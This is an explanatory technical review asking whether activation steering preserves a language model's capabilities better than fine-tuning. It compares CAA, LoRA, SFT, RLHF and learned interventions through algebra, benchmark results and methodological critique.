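# Does Inference-Time Steering Preserve a Language Model's Capabilities Better Than Fine-Tuning?

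## The claim and the methods it compares

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning, the more common method, trains the model further, which does change the weights. Fine-tuning can damage abilities it wasn't meant to affect, and researchers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting. People who work on steering often say that their method avoids most of this damage, which seems plausible because it leaves the weights unchanged.

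### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, an old Meta model still used in much steering research, has 32 layers.

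A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes each time it processes a text, so they change with the text.

For every token the model keeps a running vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B) called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

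$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is what that layer computes. The layer also draws on the streams of earlier tokens, so a word at the start of a prompt can affect a word much later. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a change at layer 13 reaches every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

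Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by matrices, which are grids of weights. A single step has the form $h = Wx + b$, where $x$ is the input vector, $W$ is the matrix, $b$ is a fixed vector called the bias, and $h$ is the output.

### The methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Given prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the trainer wants, it adjusts the weights, written $\Phi$, so that each token of each answer becomes more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

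$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Fine-tuning changes the model's original weights $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. The objective depends only on the training examples, so it has no term that preserves the model's other abilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Developers first train a second model to predict those preferences as a score, the reward $r$, and then train the language model to earn a high reward. The usual objective also charges a price for drifting away from the starting model:

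$$\max_{\Phi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(P_{\Phi} \,\|\, P_{\Phi_0})$$

The KL term measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. This penalty, which plain SFT lacks, limits how far RLHF changes the model, but only on the kinds of prompt that appear in training.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits which numbers may move. It freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and learns a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

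$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, LoRA's matrices $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536. LoRA is a way to carry out SFT or RLHF rather than an alternative to them. SFT and RLHF define what the model learns from, and either can train all the model's weights or only the LoRA matrices.

Knowledge editing aims at particular facts, say the name of a company's chief executive. The editor treats a weight matrix as a lookup table, in which the vector $k$ for the company goes in and a vector that carries the executive's name comes out. The editor then works out an output $o$ that would make the model give the new name, and solves for a weight change $\Delta$ with $(W + \Delta)k = o$. The simplest solution is

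$$\Delta = \frac{(o - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

This sets the output for $k$ exactly, but it also shifts the output for every other input that overlaps with $k$, in proportion to the overlap. Practical editing methods add further terms to limit these shifts.

Activation steering adds a vector to the activations, usually to the residual stream at one chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The steering vector $v$ is a direction that pushes the model's behaviour one way. The steering strength $\alpha$ sets how hard it pushes, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. Usually $v$ is a difference in means, which is the model's average activations on examples that show the behaviour minus its average activations on examples that do not. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which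 computes this difference from matched pairs. Both examples in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter, so most of the difference between their activations should come from the behaviour itself. While the model writes, CAA adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. Learned activation interventions, such as ReFT (representation fine-tuning) and its relatives, keep the weights frozen and train the direction by gradient descent, the same procedure that fine-tuning uses on weights.

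Steering and weight change are less distinct than this list suggests. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is arithmetically the same as changing the bias $b$.

Prompting serves as the baseline. An instruction such as "answer in one sentence" leaves the weights unchanged and affects the activations only by changing the input. Because prompting needs no training and no access to the model's internals, any other method must improve on it to justify the extra work.

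### Recovery and retention

"Steering preserves the model" can mean that switching off steering restores the original model exactly. This is true by construction, since setting $\alpha$ to zero gives $h' = h$.

The same is true of a detachable LoRA adapter. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting $BA$ recovers $W_0$. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* function temporarily switches adapters off so that the same network can also serve as the original model during preference training. *WeAct* (2026), which describes an AI agent that chooses among adapters as it works, states that with every adapter inactive, the parameters equal those of the frozen base model bit for bit. If someone merges the adapter into the weights and keeps only the merged file, recovery can be slightly inexact because computers round numbers when they add them. A reply in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Model merging leads to different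 output*, called some loss of precision from merging "inevitable". Keeping the original file avoids this problem and makes even full fine-tuning reversible, but it requires storing two models.

Being able to recover the original model is convenient, but it doesn't show how well the model works while the intervention is on, which is the only time the intervention is useful. *WeAct* makes the same distinction, noting that bitwise equality concerns only the parameters and that behaviour with the adapters available needs to be measured separately.

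The claim worth testing is that a steered model keeps more of its ability than a fine-tuned one when the intervention is on and has changed the behaviour as intended. The target effect is how much the targeted behaviour has changed, and a side effect is any other change. Capability retention is the share of the unmodified model's ability that remains.

Writers on steering do not always distinguish recovery from retention. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares steering with SFT on syllogisms and finds them about equally accurate on two of its model families. It then argues for steering because SFT alters the weights and risks catastrophic forgetting, while a steering module "can be toggled at inference time, preserving the model's general behaviour". The toggle guarantees that the original model can be recovered, but it is not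 evidence that general behaviour is retained while steering is on.

### How researchers measure ability

Most studies stand in for "ability" with a handful of public tests, called benchmarks. Five of them recur in this literature:

- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to law, and tests general knowledge and problem-solving.
- GSM8K sets school-level arithmetic word problems that take several steps.
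- HellaSwag describes an everyday situation and asks which continuation is most plausible.
- ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, selected for difficulty.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, to see whether the model repeats the falsehood.

TruthfulQA fits poorly with the other benchmarks because steering vectors often target truthfulness itself. A higher score on it may therefore be the intended effect of the steering.

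The scoring method matters as much as the choice of test. For multiple-choice questions, researchers commonly compare only the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate answers and count a question as right if the correct answer has the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything. For GSM8K, the model normally has to write out a solution, perhaps a hundred tokens long, and the grader checks the final number, which an early mistake can make wrong. The scoring method also changes how much steering the model receives. A vector added after the prompt affects only a few positions when the test scores an answer letter, but it affects every token of a written solution.

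In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied CAA to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of seven behaviours, in each direction, Raj chose a steering strength that kept the estimated loss on three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag) within three percentage points. When the same steered models had to write out solutions to GSM8K problems, their accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points. The test used only 64 problems, so just 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear fall on their own. Arithmetic may also be more fragile than general knowledge however it is scored, so the answer format may not explain the whole gap. Still, a small loss on multiple-choice tests is weak evidence about how well a steered model will do when it has to write its answers.

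### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

Turner, one of the developers of CAA, made an early version of this claim when announcing the method on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. The announcement described CAA as a technique that "generalizes better than finetuning while only slightly decreasing MMLU scores". Panickssery and colleagues likewise report in their paper that CAA "minimally reduces capabilities".

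The broadest statement is a position paper from April 2026. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering deserves a place beside fine-tuning and prompting as a standard way to adapt a model, and they rate the methods on eight criteria. Two of these line up with the distinction above. Reversibility is the extent to which one can undo or adjust a change without lasting side effects. Specificity is the precision of the change: a highly specific method improves the chosen capability with little spillover, and for language models that means little or no loss of general ability. A plus means that the literature commonly demonstrates the property, a minus that it systematically reports a limitation, and a zero that the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task. Four of the eight columns bear on capability:

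| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Specificity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Full fine-tuning and RLHF | + | + | − | − |
| LoRA | + | + | 0 | + |
| Steering with difference-in-means vectors | + | 0 | + | + |
| Learned activation interventions | + | + | + | + |
| Steering with dictionary features | 0 | + | + | + |

(Dictionary features are directions that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, finds by breaking activations down into many small components.)

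Steering has no advantage over LoRA in the reversibility column. The paper gives full fine-tuning a minus there on the grounds that going back means retraining from the base model, but anyone who has the base model can use it without retraining.

The specificity column summarizes the retention claim, but its entries rest on different kinds of evidence. Full fine-tuning gets a minus because it causes forgetting, which is a loss of ability. LoRA gets a zero because it adapts a model to whole tasks and offers no fine-grained control over behaviour. Learned activation interventions get a plus because the user can choose which layers and positions to change, and dictionary features get one because the user can pick out single concepts. The last three ratings are based on how precisely the user can target a change. A precisely targeted change can still do a good deal of damage, so readers cannot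 treat the column as a ranking of how much ability survives.

Only the plus for difference-in-means steering comes with a benchmark figure. Ostermann and colleagues cite CAA as lowering MMLU performance by 2–4%, but the results that Panickssery and colleagues published are mixed. They drew ten questions from each of the 57 subjects, cut each question down to two options, and recorded the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the right one. The model scored 0.63 without steering. They then tested seven steering vectors, adding and subtracting each at strength 1. The fourteen resulting scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, with eight below the unsteered score and six above it.

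Subtracting the hallucination vector caused the largest drop, from 0.63 to 0.57, a loss of just under 10%. But random guessing would score 0.5 on two-option questions, so the model's margin above chance fell from 0.13 to 0.07. Measured that way, capability retention was about 54%, compared with 90% by the plain ratio of scores. The table gives no margins of error, and with 570 questions some of the changes, up or down, may well be noise. "Minimally reduces capabilities" may be a fair summary of most of the fourteen numbers, but they don't show how steering compares with fine-tuning. The same paper fine-tunes Llama 2 7B Chat and compares the target effect with that of steering, but its MMLU table covers only steering.

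Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive" and list side effects from entangled concepts among the unsolved problems of steering. A more serious limitation is that a plus records what the literature demonstrates, so it can be no more informative than the measurements in that literature.

Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) had warned about this more than a year earlier in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a review of the field posted on the same forum where Turner had announced CAA. In their own experiments, steering vectors consistently degraded performance, often badly. They wrote that many steering papers either did not measure this degradation or measured it in ways that understated it. They asked researchers to run at least small versions of the popular benchmarks and to report perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts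 a sample of good text.

Some researchers have since adopted this practice. *CANS* (2026) sets the steering strength for each neuron under an explicit budget for how much the model may change on general-purpose text, and Raj's method also uses a budget. But the practice is far from universal. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports a form of steering that comes within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04% as many parameters, but lists the lack of a comprehensive study of broader side effects as a limitation.

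### What a fair comparison needs

Every method here has an adjustable strength. An operating point is the layer and strength at which someone uses or tests a method. If two methods have very different target effects at their operating points, their side effects are not comparable.

This can be badly misleading. Suppose a developer wants a model to ask a clarifying question when a request is vague. The unmodified model does so in 20% of replies and scores 60 on a test of ability.

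| Setting (all numbers invented) | Replies with the behaviour | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 20% | 60.0 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 28% | 59.5 |
| Steering, strength 4 | 80% | 48.0 |
| LoRA, scaled to a quarter | 28% | 59.8 |
| LoRA, full strength | 80% | 55.0 |

Comparing steering and LoRA at different levels of target effect can rank them wrongly. Suppose a paper reports that steering at strength 1 lowers ability by 0.5 points and LoRA at full strength lowers it by 5. Steering looks ten times gentler, but it moved the target behaviour by only 8 percentage points, against 60 for LoRA. Dividing the loss by the gain does not fix the comparison. Steering still appears better, losing 0.06 points of ability per percentage point of behaviour against LoRA's 0.08, because in this example the damage grows faster than the effect, which favours the weaker setting. At equal target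 effect, LoRA does less damage. When the behaviour reaches 80%, steering loses 12 points and LoRA loses 5; at 28%, steering loses 0.5 and LoRA loses 0.2. Other invented numbers could favour steering, but the mismatched comparison would be just as unreliable for those.

A fair test either matches the methods on target effect or reports the whole trade-off curve, with side effects plotted against target effect as strength varies. The curve is better because the curves for two methods may cross, in which case the method with fewer side effects depends on the size of the target effect. Fine-tuning doesn't usually have an adjustable strength, but it is easy to add one. Xu and colleagues multiply the change each method makes by $m$, so that LoRA becomes $(W + mBA)h + b$ and steering becomes $Wh + (b + m\,\Delta b)$. In their tests on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's general competence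 peaked near $m = 0$ for steering, LoRA and direct weight updates, and declined as $m$ moved further from zero in either direction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, an evaluation suite built around such trade-offs.

Raj turns the question round, fixing the permitted loss and looking for the largest behavioural gain that fits within it. For a budget $\varepsilon$, the chosen strength is

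$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha} \; G(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $G$ is the gain in the target behaviour and $C$ is a cautious estimate of the change on whichever of the three protected benchmarks fares worst. With a budget of one percentage point, the best permitted strength was zero in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. In those cases the model keeps all its ability because nobody has steered it.

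A fair comparison also requires testing an operating point on different questions from those used to choose it. When Raj did this, 11 of the 55 nonzero settings at the three-point budget exceeded the limit on the new questions, as did 15 of the 24 at the one-point budget. Raj notes that the low survival rate at the one-point budget may reflect conservative confidence bounds as well as real losses of ability. Each method also needs a comparable amount of tuning. Panickssery and colleagues say they did not optimise the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the loss function for their fine-tuned models, and that better fine-tuning would probably shrink the extra effect of adding CAA.

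## When a change to activations equals a change to weights

The usual argument for steering starts from the fact that it leaves the weights alone. When steering adds the same vector at every token, though, this fact is only about where someone stores the vector. Suppose the last step of a layer is $Wh + b$, and steering adds $v$ to the result:

$$(Wh + b) + v = Wh + (b + v)$$

The right-hand side describes an ordinary, unsteered model with a different bias. The equality holds for every input $h$, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers either way, and the two models assign the same probabilities to every next token. If a developer saved the second model and called it fine-tuned, nobody could distinguish it from the steered one by testing its behaviour. Llama models have no bias at this point, so $b$ is zero and $v$ becomes the bias.

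The same holds for steering on the residual stream. A transformer layer ends with an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately and adds its output to the stream. Adding $v$ to the stream right after a layer is therefore the same as giving the MLP's last matrix a bias of $v$. In Llama 2 7B, this bias has 4,096 numbers.

An ordinary bias acts on every token, but CAA adds its vector only after the user's prompt, so an exact copy of CAA needs a bias that switches on when the reply begins. A vector and a bias that have the same effect in a finished model can also train differently. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares the gradients for a trainable vector in the residual stream and a trainable bias inside the block. The vector can move in any direction, but the gradient for the bias passes back through fixed matrices, which restrict the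 directions in which the bias can move.

Some researchers now treat trained steering vectors as a kind of fine-tuning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on maths-style problems to train only the steering vectors, and in other runs trains LoRA adapters or all the weights. Ostermann and colleagues class steering as a separate paradigm that works "without parameter updates". That description fits how people use steering and how easily they can switch it off, but for a fixed vector it does not describe what the model computes.

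### Constant and input-dependent shifts

Every fixed steering vector is a weight change, but most weight changes are not fixed steering vectors. The smallest possible LoRA adapter has rank one, so $\Delta W = uk^{\top}$ for two vectors $u$ and $k$. It changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta W h = u\,(k \cdot h)$$

This shift is always in the direction $u$. Its size depends on how far the input $h$ points along $k$, whereas steering adds a shift of the same size for every input.

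We can illustrate the difference in two dimensions with the earlier example of a developer who wants clarifying questions when a request is vague. The first coordinate measures how vague the request is, the second measures how inclined the model is to ask a question, and $W$ leaves vectors unchanged. The steering vector is $v = (0, 2)$, and the adapter has $k = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$.

| | Token from a vague request | Token from a precise request |
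|---|---|---|
| Before any change | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Shift from steering, $v$ | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| After steering | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Shift from the adapter, $u(k \cdot h)$ | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| After the adapter | (2, 3) | (0, 1) |

The two methods have exactly the same effect on the vague request. On the precise request, steering pushes the model just as hard towards asking a question, though none is needed, while the adapter has no effect.

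The adapter leaves the precise request unchanged here only because $k$ was chosen conveniently. With $k = (1, 1)$, it would shift the precise request too, by $(0, 1)$. SFT fits $k$ to the training examples, and if those contain only vague requests, the objective doesn't penalize a $k$ that also responds to precise ones.

In practice, a trained adapter can come close to adding a constant vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. The tasks teach a concept without naming it, for instance by rewarding the risky option in a series of scenarios. The researchers then compared the vectors the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. An adapter of that rank could use up to 64 independent directions,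 but nearly all pairs among these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the vectors lay along almost the same line in both texts. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors may well have been longer at some tokens than at others.

Wang and colleagues also extracted that direction and added it as a fixed vector. On a task where the model must work out a hidden function such as $3x + 2$, the fixed vector matched LoRA when applied in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well. Each of these tasks revolves around one concept, so a single direction probably works unusually well on them.

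Converting weight changes into steering has worked less well for reasoning. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-one adapter recovered 73% to 90% of full fine-tuning's performance on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, mostly on mathematics. Steering with the adapter's directions gave inconclusive results. It had little effect until the steering exceeded 50 times the normal activation magnitude, and by then the model tended strongly to backtrack, writing "Wait" and similar words. The experiment was informal, but this result would be expected if much of the adapter's value lay in the factor $k \cdot h$, which controls when the adapter changes the activations.

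Whether a steering vector can reproduce an adapter's effect also depends on which matrix the adapter changes. In attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens are read, and the value and output matrices determine what is written into the stream. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves, for a simplified linear form of attention, that a rank-one change to the value or output matrix shifts the stream along one fixed direction, whatever the data. A rank-one change to the query or key matrix produces shifts whose direction depends on the context, which no single steering vector can reproduce in general.

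A constant shift at one layer can still have very different effects on different prompts, because later layers respond to it differently. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose the risky option when a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe option otherwise. They added the vector at the final token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still followed this rule with close to perfect accuracy on new examples of the kind used in training. When they restored the original model's query vectors at that token, the trigger stopped working, which suggests that the constant vector had changed which tokens the model attended to. The toy table above therefore describes only what happens at the point of intervention.

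### How closely steering can imitate fine-tuning

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* takes the comparison in the other direction, starting from a fine-tuned model and deriving the change to activations that would reproduce it. The analysis concerns the gated MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

$$y = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Fine-tuning makes small changes to all three matrices. Dropping every product of two small changes (a first-order approximation) leaves

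$$\Delta y \approx (\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[(\phi'(W_g h) \odot W_u h) \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(W_g h) \odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\big]$$

Steering the input of the MLP by $\Delta h$ gives nearly the same expression, with $W_g\Delta h$ replacing $\Delta W_g\,h$ and $W_u\Delta h$ replacing $\Delta W_u\,h$. But the first term, $(\Delta W_d)\,m$, has no counterpart, and a single $\Delta h$ would have to match both of the other terms for every token. A sufficiently flexible shift to the output of the MLP can equal any $\Delta y$.

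The paper then argues for intervening one step later, after the block has added the MLP's output back to the stream. In Llama, the MLP's output had only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the whole block's output, depending on the layer. The rest comes from the incoming stream and from attention, and fine-tuning changes those too. The later position matters for adapters that compute their shift from their input. An adapter on the MLP's output receives only that output, while one placed after the block receives the full stream. If $W_d = 0$, the first adapter's input is always zero, so it can only add a constant. For a fixed vector $v$, the two positions are equivalent, because adding $v$ just before or just after a sum gives the same total.

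An adapter that reads the sum may be unable to tell its two parts apart. A theorem in the paper gives the exact error when a linear adapter after the block tries to copy one placed on the MLP's output. The error is zero when the block's output arranges the examples in a way that preserves the information the copied adapter uses, and it grows as this arrangement diverges from the copied adapter's. Placing the adapter later is therefore not always better. The paper argues that the copy is approximately right as long as the MLP does not distort the geometry of the data too much.

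The method that comes out of this analysis adds $W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$ to the stream after every block, with $W_1$ and $W_2$ low-rank and trained by gradient descent. In most of the experiments $\phi$ is simply the identity. This is a learned activation intervention whose shift depends on the input, so it resembles LoRA more than it resembles CAA. The authors compared it with LoRA and ReFT, all at rank 8, on six benchmarks of commonsense, mathematics and long-context processing. The figures are average gaps to full fine-tuning in percentage points:

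| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Steering after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

LoRA trained about ten times as many parameters as the other two methods. The new method clearly beats ReFT, but the Qwen row contradicts the claim that it consistently outperforms LoRA. The ICML 2026 version of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* reports a gap to full fine-tuning of 0.4% to 1.5%, wider than in the preprint. In instruction tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, the new method scored 11.3% against 10.5% for LoRA, with standard errors of about half a point each, so the difference could easily be chance. Its lead was clearer in reinforcement learning on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where it scored 84.7% against 81.5%.

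A simpler version that trains one constant vector per layer is closer to what most people mean by steering. Its average gap to full fine-tuning ranged from 1.7 to 4.7 points across four models, which is small for so few parameters. However, all these figures measure how well the model learned the task, not what it forgot.

The same paper trains weights and activations together. Write the block as $x + W F(x)$, where $x$ is the incoming stream and $F(x)$ is the MLP's internal features. Changing $W$ alters only the second term. A linear adapter after the block multiplies the whole sum, so it cannot treat $x$ and $F(x)$ differently when they lie along the same directions. Training both $W$ and the adapter allows the two terms to be adjusted separately, and the paper proves that this can produce almost any linear combination of them. The proof assumes that $F$ is fixed, but full fine-tuning changes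 $F$ too.

Naively training the activation adapter and LoRA together gained little, because both learned much the same update. The adapter's output was therefore constrained to be orthogonal to LoRA's. With that constraint, joint training was best or tied for best in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, Gemma-3-1B scored 24.4% with joint training and 23.8% with a LoRA adapter that had slightly more parameters. On Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, Llama-3.2-1B scored 59.3% with joint training and 64.3% with the larger LoRA adapter. The two kinds of change seem to complement each other sometimes.

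### One family and one account of the damage

Algebraically, full weight updates, LoRA and steering all add a shift of the form $m\,(\Delta W\,h + \Delta b)$ at a layer, where $m$ is a multiplier that Xu and colleagues apply to all three. The more interesting part of their paper is an explanation of why quality falls as $m$ grows, whichever method is used.

The measurements use pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the target trait ($A_p$) and one showing its opposite ($A_n$). Preference is the log of the ratio $P(A_p)/P(A_n)$. Utility, a stand-in for competence, is the log-odds of the total probability $P(A_p) + P(A_n)$. Separating the two assumes that preference and competence are independent for a given question. Utility is also a narrow measure, because it falls when probability shifts to a sensible answer worded differently from both.

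Their explanation is geometric. During pretraining, they suppose, activations come to occupy a thin region of the space of possible vectors, which they call a manifold, and later layers learn to read activations from that region. A small push along a concept direction stays near it. A large push leaves it, and the later layers then decode the result unreliably. They model this with a validity factor that falls with distance:

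$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

The constants $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ take separate values for positive and negative $m$. Utility log-odds follow $\beta D(m) + c$, which simply decays. Preference log-odds follow $(\alpha m + \beta')D(m) + c'$, which rises almost linearly for small $m$ before the decay outweighs the rise.

These curves fit well. $R^2$, the share of variation a curve accounts for, exceeded 0.95 in most settings for all three kinds of intervention, although one LoRA fit for Qwen dropped to 0.70 on held-out test questions. But nobody has proved that the manifold exists or that leaving it causes the damage; Xu and colleagues assume both. They infer the distance from the shape of the curve, which for utility is usually a single hump. Their utility formula has eight adjustable constants, and many formulas with that many constants would fit a hump. The data do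 establish that preference and utility respond to $m$ in similar ways for weight updates and for steering, at one layer of two mid-sized models.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* provides somewhat more direct support. In its experiments, steering in a straight line passed through regions off the manifold and produced unnatural outputs. When the researchers instead optimised the interventions for natural behaviour, the resulting paths followed the curve of the activations. These experiments used tasks with a known geometry, such as cyclic sequences, and it is not obvious how far the results apply to a trait like honesty.

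### Where the equivalence fails

Adding a steering vector $v$ is exactly equivalent to changing a bias, however large $v$ is. But a given round of fine-tuning may have effects that no steering vector can reproduce, mostly because of nonlinearity. For example, suppose we add 1 to the input of $\max(0, z)$. If the input was 2, the output rises from 2 to 3, but if the input was −3, the output stays at 0. A constant change before a nonlinear step therefore becomes an input-dependent change after it. Large shifts can also make first-order estimates inaccurate. The function is flat around −3, so a first-order estimate predicts that adding 4 will leave the output at 0, but it rises to 1.

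In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an adapter's effect survives when the adapter is replaced with a constant vector. They computed the vector by differentiating a layer's activations with respect to the adapter's strength $s$ and averaging the result over many prompts. Taylor's theorem bounds the error from ignoring curvature by a term proportional to $s^2$ and to the size of the second derivatives. The error from averaging has a separate bound, which grows with how much the shift in activations varies across inputs.

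One experiment used adapters trained to make three models write in bullet points, in archaic language or through laboured analogies. Combining the adapters in the weights at every layer produced the intended style in 78% to 80% of cases. The derived vectors, applied at one layer, did so in 43% to 46%, still well above CAA's 27%. Part of the loss must come from using a single layer, so the experiment does not show how much of it comes from using a constant shift. The results by style suggest that a constant shift works less well when the style depends more on the prompt. Success fell from 94% to 66% for bullet points and from 75% to 20% for analogies, which depend far more on what the user asked.

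Steering at more layers does not easily make up the difference either. Adding a vector at each layer is still equivalent to adding a bias at each layer, but each shift now acts on activations that earlier shifts have already changed, and estimates made one layer at a time leave out this interaction. In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an informal account, Adila and Cooper, who also co-wrote *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, point out that later layers can amplify small errors, although normalisation partly limits this. They also computed the exact shift needed to reproduce a fine-tuned model at each layer and replaced it with its best linear approximation. The resulting output probabilities differed from the fine-tuned model's about as much as ReFT's did, and often more. Kunda and colleagues steered at only one layer partly because the established steering methods degrade a model's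 output when they act on too many layers at once.

Steering whose strength depends on the input is no longer a bias change, but it may be equivalent to another kind of weight change. If the strength is $k \cdot h$, the shift is $v(k \cdot h)$, which is the rank-one LoRA update from earlier with $v$ in place of $u$. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves a broader equivalence for a method that steers dictionary features by amounts learned through reinforcement learning. The method's effect equals a restricted LoRA-style update to later matrices if the model is approximately linear near the current activation. A gate that switches steering fully on or off has no such equivalent, because a fixed matrix or bias can't implement a conditional.

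Prompting also appears to work through token-specific shifts in activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that popular steering methods do not reproduce a prompt's effect on activations, but that estimating a separate steering strength for each token brings them closer and improves steering. Prompting still outperformed steering on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark whose instructions were too complex for shifts along a single direction.

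### What is left of the argument from unchanged weights

If a steering vector makes a model worse at arithmetic, adding the same vector to the bias makes it worse by exactly the same amount. Leaving the weights unchanged therefore cannot itself protect a steered model's abilities. If steering does preserve more ability than fine-tuning, the reason must be the size of the shift in activations, which inputs it affects, or what its makers optimised it for.

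A steering vector's small size may help preserve a model's capabilities, because a few thousand numbers leave little room to overwrite what the model knows. Users can also turn the strength down. But even a short vector can have any magnitude, and Xu and colleagues saw utility fall at large $m$ for vectors just as it did for LoRA. A fixed vector also starts at a disadvantage on selectivity, because it shifts the activations by the same amount at every token where it is applied, although an adapter trained on narrow data may not be much more selective.

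The training objective can matter more than the form of the intervention. Xu and colleagues tried a loss that keeps both answers in a pair probable while opening a gap between their probabilities. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2 on a combination of target concept, instruction-following and fluency. On Gemma, plain SFT gave 1.45 for a weight update, 1.52 for LoRA and 1.45 for a steering vector. The new loss raised all three to between 1.62 and 1.65, while an untrained difference-in-means vector scored 1.06. On Qwen, the steering vector scored 1.58 with plain SFT and LoRA scored 1.32, but with the new loss they scored 1.65 and 1.64 respectively. The test set had only 80 prompts, so steering's lead under plain SFT may not hold up on a larger one.

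## What fine-tuning costs: full training, RLHF and low-rank adapters

Steering can preserve capabilities better than fine-tuning only to the extent that fine-tuning damages them, and estimates of that damage vary widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares SFT models with their parent models and reports an average loss of 33.2 percentage points in general capabilities such as instruction-following. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used SFT to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's chemistry score by 34.6 points, while its average score on other abilities fell by only 1.4 points. Training choices probably explain much of this difference, though the tests and models also differed.

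### Why the loss function misses the damage

SFT repeats one step many times. The training program measures how badly the model predicts a few example answers (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss fastest (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in that direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. For a single matrix with output $Wx$, one step on one example changes the matrix by

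$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, x^{\top}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. For some other input $x'$, the output then changes by

$$\Delta W x' = -\eta\, g\,(x \cdot x')$$

Training on $x$ also changes the output for every input that overlaps with $x$, as also happens in knowledge editing. Overlap is common in a language model because the same matrices process every text.

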